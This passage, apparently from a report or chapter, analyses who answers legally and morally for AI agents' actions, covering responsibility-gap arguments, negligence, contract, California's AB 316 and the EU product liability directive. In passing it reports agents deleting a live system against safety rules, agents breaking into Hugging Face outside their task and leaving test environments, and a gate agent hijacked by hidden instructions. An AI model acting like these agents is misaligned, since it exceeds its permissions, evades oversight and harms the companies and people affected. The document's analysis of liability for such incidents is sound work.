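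The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted by the United Nations' trade law commission in 2024, addresses unexpected actions more directly. It is a template that has no force until a country enacts it. Article 7 lets the parties agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't agreed, an action is attributed to the party that used the system for that purpose. Under article 8, the other party can't rely on an action if the party it is attributed to could not reasonably have expected it, and the other party knew this or could reasonably be expected to have known it.

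Suppose the furniture maker buys about five oak boards a week, and its agent orders 5,000. The supplier knows the usual quantity, so the furniture maker has a good case under article 8. If the agent orders eight, the supplier has no reason to suspect anything, and the order stands. The rule protects the other party's reasonable reliance and doesn't depend on what a programmer intended, so it works for language models as well as deterministic software.

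It would not clearly have decided *Quoine*. The two customers could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market price. But nobody at B2C2 was watching when the programs traded at midnight, so a court would still have to choose between what B2C2 could have known then and what it saw the next morning.

### Who gains when reversal is easier

Easier reversal protects customers from their agents' mistakes, and it may bring card networks more business, as American Express expects. Merchants pay much of the cost. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that disputed charges are usually neutral for card issuers but expensive for merchants, who can lose the sale and also pay to handle the dispute. Merchants may respond by raising prices for everyone or refusing agents. If transactions are final, the customer bears the loss instead. Neither rule by itself puts any cost on the agent's developer,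 who is often best able to make the agent more reliable.

A customer who has changed her mind can also blame the agent, and without a record of her instructions the shop can't easily disprove her claim. Suppose agents place 1,000 orders for $100 shoes, and ten of the orders are mistakes. A wrong pair is worth $40 to the buyer, so a refund makes her $60 better off, while the return costs the shop $15. The net gain is $45 per mistake, or $450 in all. If a buyer makes a false claim about shoes that are worth $95 to her, she gains $5 from the refund and the return costs the shop $15, for a net loss of $10. Forty-five false claims would cancel the benefit of correcting all ten mistakes.

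The condition in section 10 that the customer must return the goods reduces what she can gain from a false claim. If she could keep the shoes and still get a refund, the claim would be worth $100 to her rather than $5. The condition is less useful for things the buyer can't give back, such as a concert she attended or a report she has read. For these, a shop needs better evidence of what the buyer authorised, so a signed mandate is more useful.

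A short delay can reduce the conflict between finality and correction. If a shoe shop waits an hour before packing an agent's order, the buyer can cancel before the shop has acted on it, and the wait does little harm. The same delay would be a bigger problem for an airline, which must either hold the seat for that hour or risk selling it to someone else.

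## Deciding who answers when no person chose the action

A shop can refund a mistaken order without deciding that anyone did wrong. But when nobody can reverse a harm, the people it hurt usually want someone to answer for it. The company may reply that no person chose the action, although California law now bars a version of that reply as a defence in court. Some philosophers, however, think a machine can cause a harm for which nobody is morally responsible, and they call this a "responsibility gap".

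### The argument for a gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that the operating manual determines who is responsible for what an ordinary machine does. The manual describes how the machine will behave, so an operator who follows it takes over both control and responsibility. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode.

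No manual can specify everything a learning machine will do. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to traffic in the building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a similar argument about an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers. Together, the two papers support this argument:

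1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and enough knowledge to foresee it.
2. Nobody has enough control or foresight over a particular act of a learning system.
3. The system itself can't be responsible.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible.

Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the commander or the weapon itself could be responsible for the deaths. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, and an autonomous system can make choices they didn't predict. The commander sent the weapon into battle but did not choose the target. The weapon can't be responsible either, because responsibility implies the possibility of punishment, and punishment requires a capacity to suffer, which the weapon lacks. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders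 to control them but are too young to be responsible for what they do.

He concludes that using these weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths. Matthias thinks society won't give up learning machines, so it will have to change its moral practice and laws.

Neither argument transfers directly to current agents. Matthias's relies heavily on machines that keep learning while they work, but a deployed agent's weights (the numbers set by training) normally stay fixed, as Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone note in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026). The agent is still hard to predict, because its actions depend on everything it reads and partly on chance. Sparrow was writing about future machines with goals of their own, and he accepted that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were comparable to other long-range weapons.

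### Control, foresight and due care

One reply is that somebody controlled the decision to deploy the system. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) trace an agent's deletion of a live system to the people who defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its deployment. They think the word "autonomous" obscures these choices. Engineers use it for software that works without a prompt at each step, whereas Kantian philosophers use it for a being that can give itself moral principles. An agent can be autonomous in the engineers' sense without relieving anyone of responsibility.

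Sparrow anticipated this reply. He agrees that a commander who fires artillery accepts the risk that a shell will miss its target and is responsible if it does. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, he argues, we would be blaming her for a decision she didn't control. This objection has little force in a case like PocketOS, where people controlled the token's permissions and could have added the missing delay, whether or not the agent "really" chose anything. But it does show a limit to the reply, because a manager who carefully deploys a well-tested agent has not done the same wrong as one who orders a deletion, even if the same data is lost.

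Foresight doesn't have to be exact either. Suppose a company's agent deletes the wrong file once in 10,000 tasks and performs 50,000 tasks a year. Nobody can predict which files it will delete, but the company can expect about five mistakes a year and keep backups. Matthias rejects statistical knowledge as an answer because it doesn't guarantee that a particular machine will avoid errors. That standard seems too demanding. A driver who speeds past a school doesn't know which child might run into the road, but is still responsible for hitting one.

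This reply is too easy to give if the harm can be described very generally, since anyone can foresee that an agent might do "something harmful". A better test is whether a person could have foreseen a harm specific enough to suggest a precaution. The risk that an agent will delete live data passes this test, because it suggests keeping a backup or giving the agent a narrower access token. It is less clear that OpenAI could have foreseen its agents recruiting one another through a service for software packages, at least before its monitoring tool raised an alert in June.

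Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, further limits the cases in which a gap could exist. He imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle she can't control or predict and doesn't try to reduce the risks. If it injures bystanders, she is responsible because she was careless. A gap can therefore exist only where everyone took due care and nobody intended harm, and Königs challenges those who believe in gaps to specify when this happens. He also thinks any remaining gaps would be fairly harmless, because careless people would still face blame, claims for compensation and punishment.

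Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a responsibility gap nobody minds makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. The dispute is mostly about how to define a gap, since Königs had already written that if a gap is a problem by definition, his claim becomes that there are no gaps.

A more serious difficulty is that Königs sets aside the "problem of many hands", in which many people each contribute a little to a harm. This is usual with agents, and it can give every contributor a plausible excuse. The victim's loss also remains even if everyone took care. Königs partly answers this by separating compensation from blame, and suggests that it may be fair to make a blameless person pay for damage they caused.

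Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He sees responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new machines, partly because it includes asking for explanations and correcting conduct as well as blaming people. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), accepts that there are gaps but welcomes some of them, because handing a tragic choice to a machine can spare people the burden of making it. For example, a hospital might let a machine decide which of two patients gets its only ventilator. Even then, someone should have to answer for how the hospital set up the machine.

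If nobody is responsible for what an agent does, someone could agree to take responsibility. One proposal is that a senior commander could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. Sparrow's worry about fairness still applies, because agreeing to take the blame doesn't give the commander control over the act. Kiener asks in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* whether a person can take on responsibility just by declaring it. He rejects the idea that people can volunteer for blame and punishment, but defends the idea that they can make themselves answerable for the harm. That seems fairer, since someone can explain a harm and help to repair it without being guilty of it. But a company could abuse the idea by asking a junior employee to volunteer.

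### Blame for the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes people who take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had limited control over it. They protect the system by taking the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

Her main example is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water, so the operators relied on a misleading reading, concluded there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, although the plant's managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

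Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) describes a similar pattern in the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice caused the speed sensors to send faulty data to the autopilot, which switched itself off as designed. The surprised pilots then had to fly through a storm while many alarms sounded.

Elish argues that the public focused on the operators at Three Mile Island and overlooked the designers, managers and regulators who had shaped what the operators could see and do, though she doesn't claim that the operators made no mistakes.

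The same could happen to an employee who approves an agent's work. Suppose an agent closes the furniture maker's annual accounts in 400 steps and asks a clerk to approve 60 of them. She approves copying a supplier file to a shared folder. The agent had made that folder public 40 steps earlier, so the suppliers' bank details leak. The log records her name and that she approved the step after four seconds.

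Refusing would have prevented the leak, so her approval was a cause, with a degree of responsibility of 1 under Chockler and Halpern's definition. Blame also depends on what she could have known and done. The prompt showed the folder's name but not that it was public, and she had half an hour to review all 60 requests. Whoever designed this procedure could have predicted her approval, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most dangerous commands.

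The employee who approved the action would deserve more blame if the prompt had included a clear warning, she had had time to read it, and her manager would have accepted a refusal. Otherwise, the people who wrote the prompt, decided how fast she had to work and let the agent change folder permissions should answer first. An investigator can't identify them from a log that names only the approver, so the company should also record who set up the approval step.

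### The Accountability Horizon

A theorem published in April 2026 seems to put the responsibility gap on a mathematical footing. Tibebu and Shemtaga, in *The Accountability Horizon*, consider groups of people and AI agents, and ask whether anyone can divide responsibility for every type of outcome so that four conditions hold:

- Nobody has a share unless their action affected the outcome.
- Nobody's share is larger than the probability they could have given the outcome when they acted.
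- At least one share is above a fixed minimum.
- The shares add up to 1.

They measure an AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. The theorem covers groups with a feedback loop between people and AI agents, such as a doctor who corrects a diagnostic model that then changes its advice. If the smallest such loop has n members, the threshold is:

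threshold = 1 − 1/n

When every AI agent in these loops is above the autonomy threshold, no division of responsibility meets all four conditions. The threshold is 0.5 for a loop of two, about 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten.

The proof adds up the largest shares of responsibility that the members can have. Some outcomes depend only on the loop's members, so nobody else can have a share. Each member struggles to predict these outcomes, because they depend on AI agents whose beliefs and choices the member can't fully see. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that if the lowest autonomy is Λ, no member can give the outcome a probability above 1 − Λ. The n members can therefore have at most n × (1 − Λ) between them. With three members and a lowest autonomy of 0.7, each can have at most 0.3, for a total of at most 0.9. The shares must add up to 1, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

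A critic would drop the condition that limits each share to a predicted probability. Suppose a woman drops a brick from a roof, knowing it has a one-in-ten chance of hitting someone, and it hits someone. Her share can't exceed 0.1, so nine-tenths of the responsibility belongs to nobody, although no AI was involved and everyone knows who dropped the brick. The example also contradicts Tibebu and Shemtaga's claim that a satisfactory division always exists below the threshold. Their proof assumes that the members' probabilities add up to at least 1, and here they add up to 0.1.

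The limit of 1 − Λ is also doubtful. It is zero at full autonomy, but anyone who knows that a group of agents caused a certain harm in half of its past runs can estimate the probability of that harm at about one half without understanding how the agents choose their actions.

Foresight makes more sense as a test that a person either passes or fails. Someone who should have foreseen a harm can then be fully responsible for it, even if it was unlikely. This change removes the contradiction whenever at least one member of the loop should have foreseen the harm. The model also gives no share of responsibility to a person outside the loop who decided to run it, though critics of the responsibility gap usually have that person in mind.

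Tibebu and Shemtaga also consider requiring people to allocate only 80 per cent of the responsibility, which raises the threshold for three members to about 0.73, and letting the group's joint effect justify each share, which removes the threshold. They point out that courts can already hold each of several defendants liable for the whole of an indivisible harm. Their tests on 3,000 randomly generated systems show that the formulas are consistent with each other but don't show that real companies are near the threshold.

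### Choosing an accountable person

A company doesn't have to settle these arguments before it decides who will answer for an agent. Before the agent starts, it can name a person who has:

1. authority to stop the agent, and anything the agent has started, without asking permission;
2. access to the records of what the agent did, including its permissions and approvals;
3. resources to repair the damage, meaning staff, money and the right to use them.

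The clerk who approved the file copy has none of these. The chief executive probably has all three but may know little about the agent, so the company should choose the most junior person who qualifies. If only the chief executive qualifies, the company can give the missing powers to someone closer to the work. The named person has to explain what happened and organise the repair but is not automatically to blame, which avoids the unfairness that worried Sparrow.

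A supervising AI agent could hold all three powers, so the rule has to require a human. Lasser-Chere and colleagues argue that discipline and chains of accountability depend on someone who persists over time and bears responsibility for their choices, and that a deployed agent doesn't qualify. Whether the law should treat agents as persons is a separate question. People outside the company also need a way to reach the named person. Crabby Rathbun's operator could stop the agent and read its records, but Shambaugh had no way to contact the operator.

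The rule is harder to apply when several companies are involved. Suppose a travel agency uses an AI agent that a software vendor built and runs. One night the agent misreads an instruction and cancels 200 rooms at a hotel chain, which resells 60 of them by morning.

| Power | Travel agency's operations manager | Vendor's support manager | Hotel chain's reservations manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | Only by asking the vendor | Yes | Can only block its requests to the hotels |
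| Read the records | Monthly summaries | The agent's full log | The hotels' booking records |
| Repair the damage | Can rebook and refund customers | Has no budget for customers' losses | Can restore the 140 unsold rooms |

None of the three managers qualifies as the accountable person, and each could truthfully tell a stranded guest that someone else has a power they lack. The travel agency should supply that person, because it chose to use the AI agent and took the guests' bookings. Hydari and Muzaffar argue that a company can delegate a task without transferring responsibility for the result. They add that some responsibilities are easier to transfer by contract than others.

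The agency should therefore obtain the missing powers before it starts using the agent. It needs a stop switch that its own manager can use at night, direct access to the vendor's log, and an agreement that the hotels will hold cancelled rooms for 24 hours. With these, the manager could have stopped the agent, found the 200 cancellations and restored every room before anyone else booked it.

The vendor should name someone too, because the same fault may affect other travel agencies. If the vendor refuses to share the log, the agency's manager can't explain a cancellation to a guest, so the agency shouldn't let the AI agent cancel bookings.

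## Claiming damages under existing law

Naming a person to answer for an agent doesn't settle who pays for the losses that remain after repairs. To recover those losses, a claimant needs legal grounds for a claim against somebody who can pay. The main grounds are negligence, a company's liability for those who act for it, contract, and product liability. All four are much older than AI agents, and the details differ between countries and US states.

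Two invented cases show how the routes work. A small architecture firm in Munich pays a software vendor €200 a month for an agent that organises its drawings. One night the agent deletes every current project along with the backups. Redrawing the plans costs €140,000 and the firm loses €60,000 of profit on a cancelled contract, for a total loss of €200,000. In the second case, an agent that controls the car-park gate of an office building closes it on a visitor and breaks her wrist. The injury costs her €3,000 in medical bills and €9,000 in lost earnings.

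### Negligence

To win in negligence, a claimant generally has to prove that:

1. the defendant had a duty to take care not to harm them;
2. the defendant did less than a reasonably careful person would have done;
3. this carelessness caused the harm;
4. the harm was foreseeable and of a kind that the law compensates.

The visitor should have little trouble showing that she was owed a duty, since whoever runs a building must take care not to injure the people who enter it. Carelessness is harder to prove because she has to find something that a person did or failed to do, and the agent closing the gate at the wrong moment isn't enough. She might show that the building's owner ignored earlier complaints, or that the gate's maker never tested the agent with someone standing in the way.

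In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested a rough test. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. Suppose a separate backup would have cost the architects' vendor €600 a year, and the agent had a one-in-100 chance each year of deleting everything. P × L is then 0.01 × €200,000, or €2,000, so the vendor should have paid for the backup. If the chance was one in 1,000, the expected loss was only €200 and the vendor was not careless by this test. With an agent, P may be anyone's guess, because the vendor may have changed the model last month and have no record of how often the new version fails. The vendor can also apply the test to the architects, who could have kept a backup themselves. A court may reduce their damages because they didn't.

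To prove causation in a US civil court, a claimant usually has to show that the defendant's carelessness more likely than not caused the harm. Rerunning the agent could help show this. In Anthropic's reruns of Claude Opus 4.7, the lack of an access notice made the difference in at least 67 per cent of the runs that contacted a real company. That would meet the test if the court accepted the reruns as evidence. If the notice had reduced contacts only from 69 to 40 per hundred runs, the figure would be (69 − 40) ÷ 69, or 42 per cent, and the claimant would get nothing.

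Some US courts soften this all-or-nothing rule in medical cases by compensating a patient for a lost chance of recovery. Under that approach, a 42 per cent chance of saving the architects' files would be worth €84,000. A court would have to extend this approach well beyond medicine to award that sum.

The architects' biggest problem is that their loss may count as purely financial, meaning that it doesn't follow from an injury or from damage to property. Courts in many countries restrict negligence claims for such losses. German tort law generally protects life, health and property but not money as such, and it is doubtful whether files on somebody else's server count as the architects' property.

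### When a company answers for those who act for it

An employer has to pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Similar rules can apply to a principal, meaning someone who authorises another to act for them. The law firm Baker McKenzie expects US courts to look to the people and companies behind an AI agent, and thinks the permissions and credentials they gave it will help show what authority it had.

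The claimant must still prove that the employee or representative did something wrong, which is difficult when the actor is software. Negligence compares a person's conduct with that of a careful person, and the law does not treat a program as a person who can be careless. If an engineer at the vendor carelessly gave the agent permission to delete backups, the vendor is liable for the engineer's mistake under the usual rules. But if every employee took care and only the agent made a mistake, there may be no wrongful act for which the vendor is liable.

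Lawyers often cite *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, to show that a company can't disclaim responsibility for its software. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying his ticket. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy did not allow applications after travel. It argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

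The case is weaker support than its fame suggests. The tribunal held the airline liable for its own negligence, not for a wrong by the chatbot. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind courts. The chatbot also gave a wrong answer rather than taking an action. Moffatt had a screenshot of the answer, so nobody had to investigate what the software had done.

The US case *Mobley v Workday* tests whether a software vendor can be liable as its customers' agent, in the legal sense of a person or company that acts for another. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, alleging that Workday's screening software discriminated against job applicants. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday. This theory doesn't require the law to hold software responsible, because Workday is a company and can be held responsible for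 what it does on an employer's behalf.

In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to sue Workday as a group, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In March 2026, HR Dive reported, Lin held that job applicants can bring age claims over a practice that affects older people more, even if nobody intended this. In June she let claims under California law and federal disability law proceed, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday says its tools look only at qualifications and don't make hiring decisions.

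No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two motions from 10 November in which Workday asked Judge Lin to stop the group claims. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and each must have been "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" by Workday's AI features. Workday argues that there is no evidence of this for the great majority. It adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

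That comparison resembles a but-for test but is incomplete. Both groups of employers could reject or ignore applicants, and one group could still do so more often. A rejected applicant also cannot see whether software scored her, because Workday and the employers hold the records. The hearing on both motions is on 9 March 2027.

### Contract

To win damages for breach of contract, a claimant has to prove a binding agreement, a broken promise and a resulting loss. It often doesn't matter whether the vendor was careless or whether the agent acted autonomously. If the vendor promised the architects that its agent would never delete a project without approval, the architects need only the contract, the log of the deletion and their bills.

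Vendors seldom promise this much. If the contract promises only reasonable care in providing the service, the architects again have to show what the vendor should have done differently. Software contracts also commonly limit damages to the fees for a certain period. With a limit of twelve months' fees, the architects would get €2,400, or 1.2 per cent of their loss. German courts are fairly willing to strike out such limits in standard terms, even between businesses, so the architects should challenge the clause before accepting the €2,400.

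The visitor has no contract with the building's owner or the gate's maker. The owner probably has a contract with the maker, and may use it to recover whatever the owner pays her.

Sometimes the agent made the contract. In the US, the E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents a party from rejecting a contract solely because an "electronic agent" formed it, provided the agent's action is legally attributable to that party. Baker McKenzie notes that this leaves courts to decide when to attribute an agent's action to a party. A supplier who wants to enforce an agent's order therefore has to show that the buyer authorised the agent or made it look authorised. Whether the buyer can get a refund depends on the payment and sales rules described earlier.

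### The defence that California removed

Since January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* (bill AB 316) has barred the defence "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". It applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff.

The section expressly preserves other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. It also lets the defendant present evidence of "the comparative fault of any other person or entity". If the architects were in California, their vendor could no longer argue that the agent had chosen to delete the files and that the vendor was therefore not responsible. It could still argue that:

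- a fault at the storage company would have destroyed the files that night anyway (causation);
- nobody could have foreseen that a filing agent would find and use an administrator's password (foreseeability);
- the architects had left that password in a project folder (comparative fault).

If a jury accepted the last argument and put 30 per cent of the fault on the architects, their damages would fall from €200,000 to €140,000.

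The section doesn't create a new claim, so the architects would still need to prove negligence, a breach of contract or a defective product. Baker McKenzie thinks the section rejects the idea that an AI system's autonomy breaks the chain of accountability. It does, but a defendant is still allowed to argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. That argument can come close to the forbidden defence, and the section gives no test for telling them apart. The vendor does have to support its argument with evidence of what people knew. If its own tests or customers' complaints had revealed earlier unwanted deletions, the architects could use them to rebut the argument.

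### Hacking law and the Federal Trade Commission

The most important US ruling of 2026 on an agent's actions concerns access to computers. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser whose AI assistant can shop for its user. Amazon sued Perplexity, partly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. The Act lets a company sue someone who intentionally accesses its computers without authorisation, obtains information and causes at least $5,000 of loss in a year. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts.

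On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set that order aside. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the judges treated the assistant as a tool and the user as the person who accesses Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the user's machine. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but those servers never contact Amazon's. The court left its ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

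Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on these claims. The court's reasoning also depended on how Comet works. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's systems and had no shopper directing them, so OpenAI could not simply attribute the break-in to a user.

The ruling could leave a victim with nobody to sue under the hacking law. Suppose a shopper asks her AI assistant to find a chair, and it gets into a part of the shop's system that is closed to customers. On the court's reading, the shopper, not the assistant's maker, accessed the system, but she never intended to enter the closed part. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that the law professor Paul Ohm raised this problem of intent at a Senate hearing in the autumn.

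According to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), another law professor, Gabriel Weil, has warned that an agent might do something criminal by human standards, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". His warning is strongest for laws that require intent. Negligence doesn't require it, so the shop could still sue a maker that had carelessly left out an obvious safeguard, although the restrictions on financial loss might apply.

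Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), thinks the idea of a rogue agent is mostly an excuse. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he compared an agent to any other tool that does what someone tells it to. According to Brinsa, he claimed that when companies said a system had escaped human control, audit trails later showed that it had been following instructions. Ferguson wants to use the FTC's existing powers before asking for new laws. Zweifel-Keegan writes that the agency has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, which reportedly covers their safety controls and the incidents in which agents left their test environments.

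Ferguson's description doesn't fit the best-documented incidents very well. The PocketOS agent broke written safety rules, and METR found that OpenAI's agents recognised that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task. The companies can be held responsible even if his description is wrong, because they gave the agents access and left out the safeguards.

It is also unclear how far Ferguson would go against developers. In 2024 he dissented from an FTC case against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. According to Brinsa, he argued that selling a product with lawful and unlawful uses breaks the law only if the seller knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will misuse it. A developer could cite that reasoning if a customer had given its agent far too much access. In any case, only the FTC can enforce the FTC Act, so the architects and the visitor can't sue under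 it. An investigation might still uncover records that help other claimants.

### Product liability and the new EU directive

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. US courts have not settled whether software counts as a product, and they usually reject these claims when the only loss is financial.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles the first point for EU countries by including software in its definition of a product. It applies to products that come onto the market after 8 December 2026, and each country has to put its rules into national law. The original text said 9 December, which left a one-day gap because the older directive covers only products from before that day. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap. If the maker sold the car-park gate in 2025, the visitor has to use the older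 rules. The new directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity.

The visitor must prove that the product was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider any ability the product has to keep learning and the foreseeable effects on it of other connected products. An agent's autonomy makes a defect hard to prove, because an agent that makes one wrong decision in a million may still be as safe as people are entitled to expect, and the visitor can't easily find out whether the decision that injured her was the only wrong one.

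The directive gives her several kinds of help:

1. If she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the maker to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
2. The court presumes a defect if the maker doesn't disclose that evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
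3. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the injury if such a defect typically causes such injuries.
4. If technical complexity still makes her case excessively difficult, she needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must presume it.

The maker can rebut each presumption. If a gate closes on a visitor who is in plain view, the visitor can probably rely on the obvious malfunction and may never need to explain the model. The fourth kind of help matters more when the failure is subtle, particularly in countries such as Germany, where judges normally have to be convinced of a fact rather than think it probable.

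The disclosure rule covers only evidence that the maker has. A maker that never logged the agent's commands has no log to hand over, and may argue that it withheld nothing. The visitor could then cite the missing log as a reason her case is excessively difficult to prove.

A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product came onto the market. This defence fails if the defect came from software, an update, a missing safety update or a connected digital service within the maker's control. Suppose the gate was safe when the maker sold it in January 2027, but a July update to the agent made the gate close too early. The maker is liable. It would also be liable if it had known how to stop the gate trapping people but had not sent out the necessary update.

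Another defence applies if scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect. The maker has to prove this both for the day the product went on sale and for the time it was under the maker's control. A company that still updates its agent may therefore find the defence harder to use after other companies publish reports of similar accidents. Countries can remove the defence for certain products.

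The company whose language model runs inside the gate can also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. The building's owner normally can't be, because using a product does not make someone its manufacturer. But the owner can become liable by substantially modifying the gate and putting it back into service. Connecting a general office agent to a gate that came with simple controls might count as a substantial modification, because it could change the gate's performance and create a new danger. If a stranger caused the accident by hiding instructions in a message the agent read, the maker of a defective gate still owes the visitor full compensation, and a contract can't take away the visitor's right to it.

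### Why financial loss falls outside

The directive lets only natural persons, meaning human beings, claim for their own damage, and only for three types:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for professional purposes.

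Compensation covers the financial losses that follow from this damage. The visitor can claim her €9,000 in lost earnings because they resulted from an injury. Someone whose agent destroys her family photographs can claim the €300 that a specialist charges to recover them. The directive doesn't cover pure financial loss, which is loss that doesn't follow from an injury, damaged property or lost data. If the agent books her a €600 flight to the wrong city, she therefore gets nothing under the directive.

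The architects' data was destroyed, but their claim fails because a firm is not a natural person and the drawings were professional data. An architect working alone couldn't claim for the drawings either, because she used them professionally. A family laptop that she also uses for work would count as property, since she doesn't use it exclusively for her profession. The wording for data is stricter, so a contact list that she uses for both clients and friends probably isn't covered.

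Lawmakers have a reason to limit these claims. One faulty update could interrupt thousands of businesses, each with its own lost sales, and businesses can deal with some of that risk through contracts and backups. The architects can still sue under national law, but without the easier rules of proof in the proposed EU AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission has withdrawn.

The table applies each route to both cases.

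| Route | Likely defendant | Proof needed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The architects' data, €200,000** | | | |
| Negligence | The vendor | A missing precaution that would have saved the files | Limits on financial loss; the firm kept no backup of its own |
| Employer's liability | The vendor | A careless employee, such as the engineer who allowed deletions | Fails if only the software went wrong |
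| Contract | The vendor | A promise, its breach and the loss | A €2,400 limit, if it is valid |
| Product liability, EU | None | No proof would be enough | Excludes firms and professional data |
| Product liability, US | The vendor | That the agent is a product and was defective | Usually excludes purely financial loss |
| **The visitor's injury** | | | |
| Negligence | The building's owner or the gate's maker | A missing precaution that would have prevented the injury | Both may have taken reasonable care |
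| Employer's liability | The building's owner | A careless employee, such as one who switched off a sensor | Fails if only the software went wrong |
| Contract | None | A contract with the visitor | She has none |
| Product liability, EU | The gate's maker, or the maker of a defective component | A defect, the injury and a link, with the help of presumptions | The maker may rebut them |
| Product liability, US | The gate's maker | A defect in the gate or its software | No equivalent set of presumptions; experts are expensive |

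The visitor has a good chance of recovering damages if the new directive applies, even if nobody learns why the agent closed the gate. The architects have a much larger loss and depend mainly on a contract that the vendor probably wrote. They should negotiate before giving the agent access, for instance by asking for a higher limit on damages and a separate backup that the agent can't delete.

### Refinement or escape

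Maarten Herbosch, a Belgian law professor, argues in *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) that tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, needs only targeted changes to deal with cases like these. He criticises scholars who assume that AI is uniquely disruptive. He points out that uncertain causation is familiar from medical malpractice, where doctors often can't say whether a patient would have recovered with better treatment.

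Herbosch sees special difficulties with highly complex systems and with systems whose benefits go largely to people who don't pay for them. For example, a diagnostic agent might create €10 million of benefits, cause €3 million of harm and earn its developer €2 million. A developer who had to pay for all the harm would withdraw the agent, although society is €7 million better off with it.

One of Herbosch's refinements would treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. In US law, an item has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, like a bottle with a crack in it, and the maker is liable even if it was careful. For a design defect, the claimant often has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so an agent's faults look like design defects, and the architects would need an expert to describe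 a better way of training it. Under Herbosch's proposal, they would not need to show a better way, but they would still have to connect the training data to the deletion. Even with full access to its own model, Anthropic found no single root cause in training for Mythos 5's behaviour.

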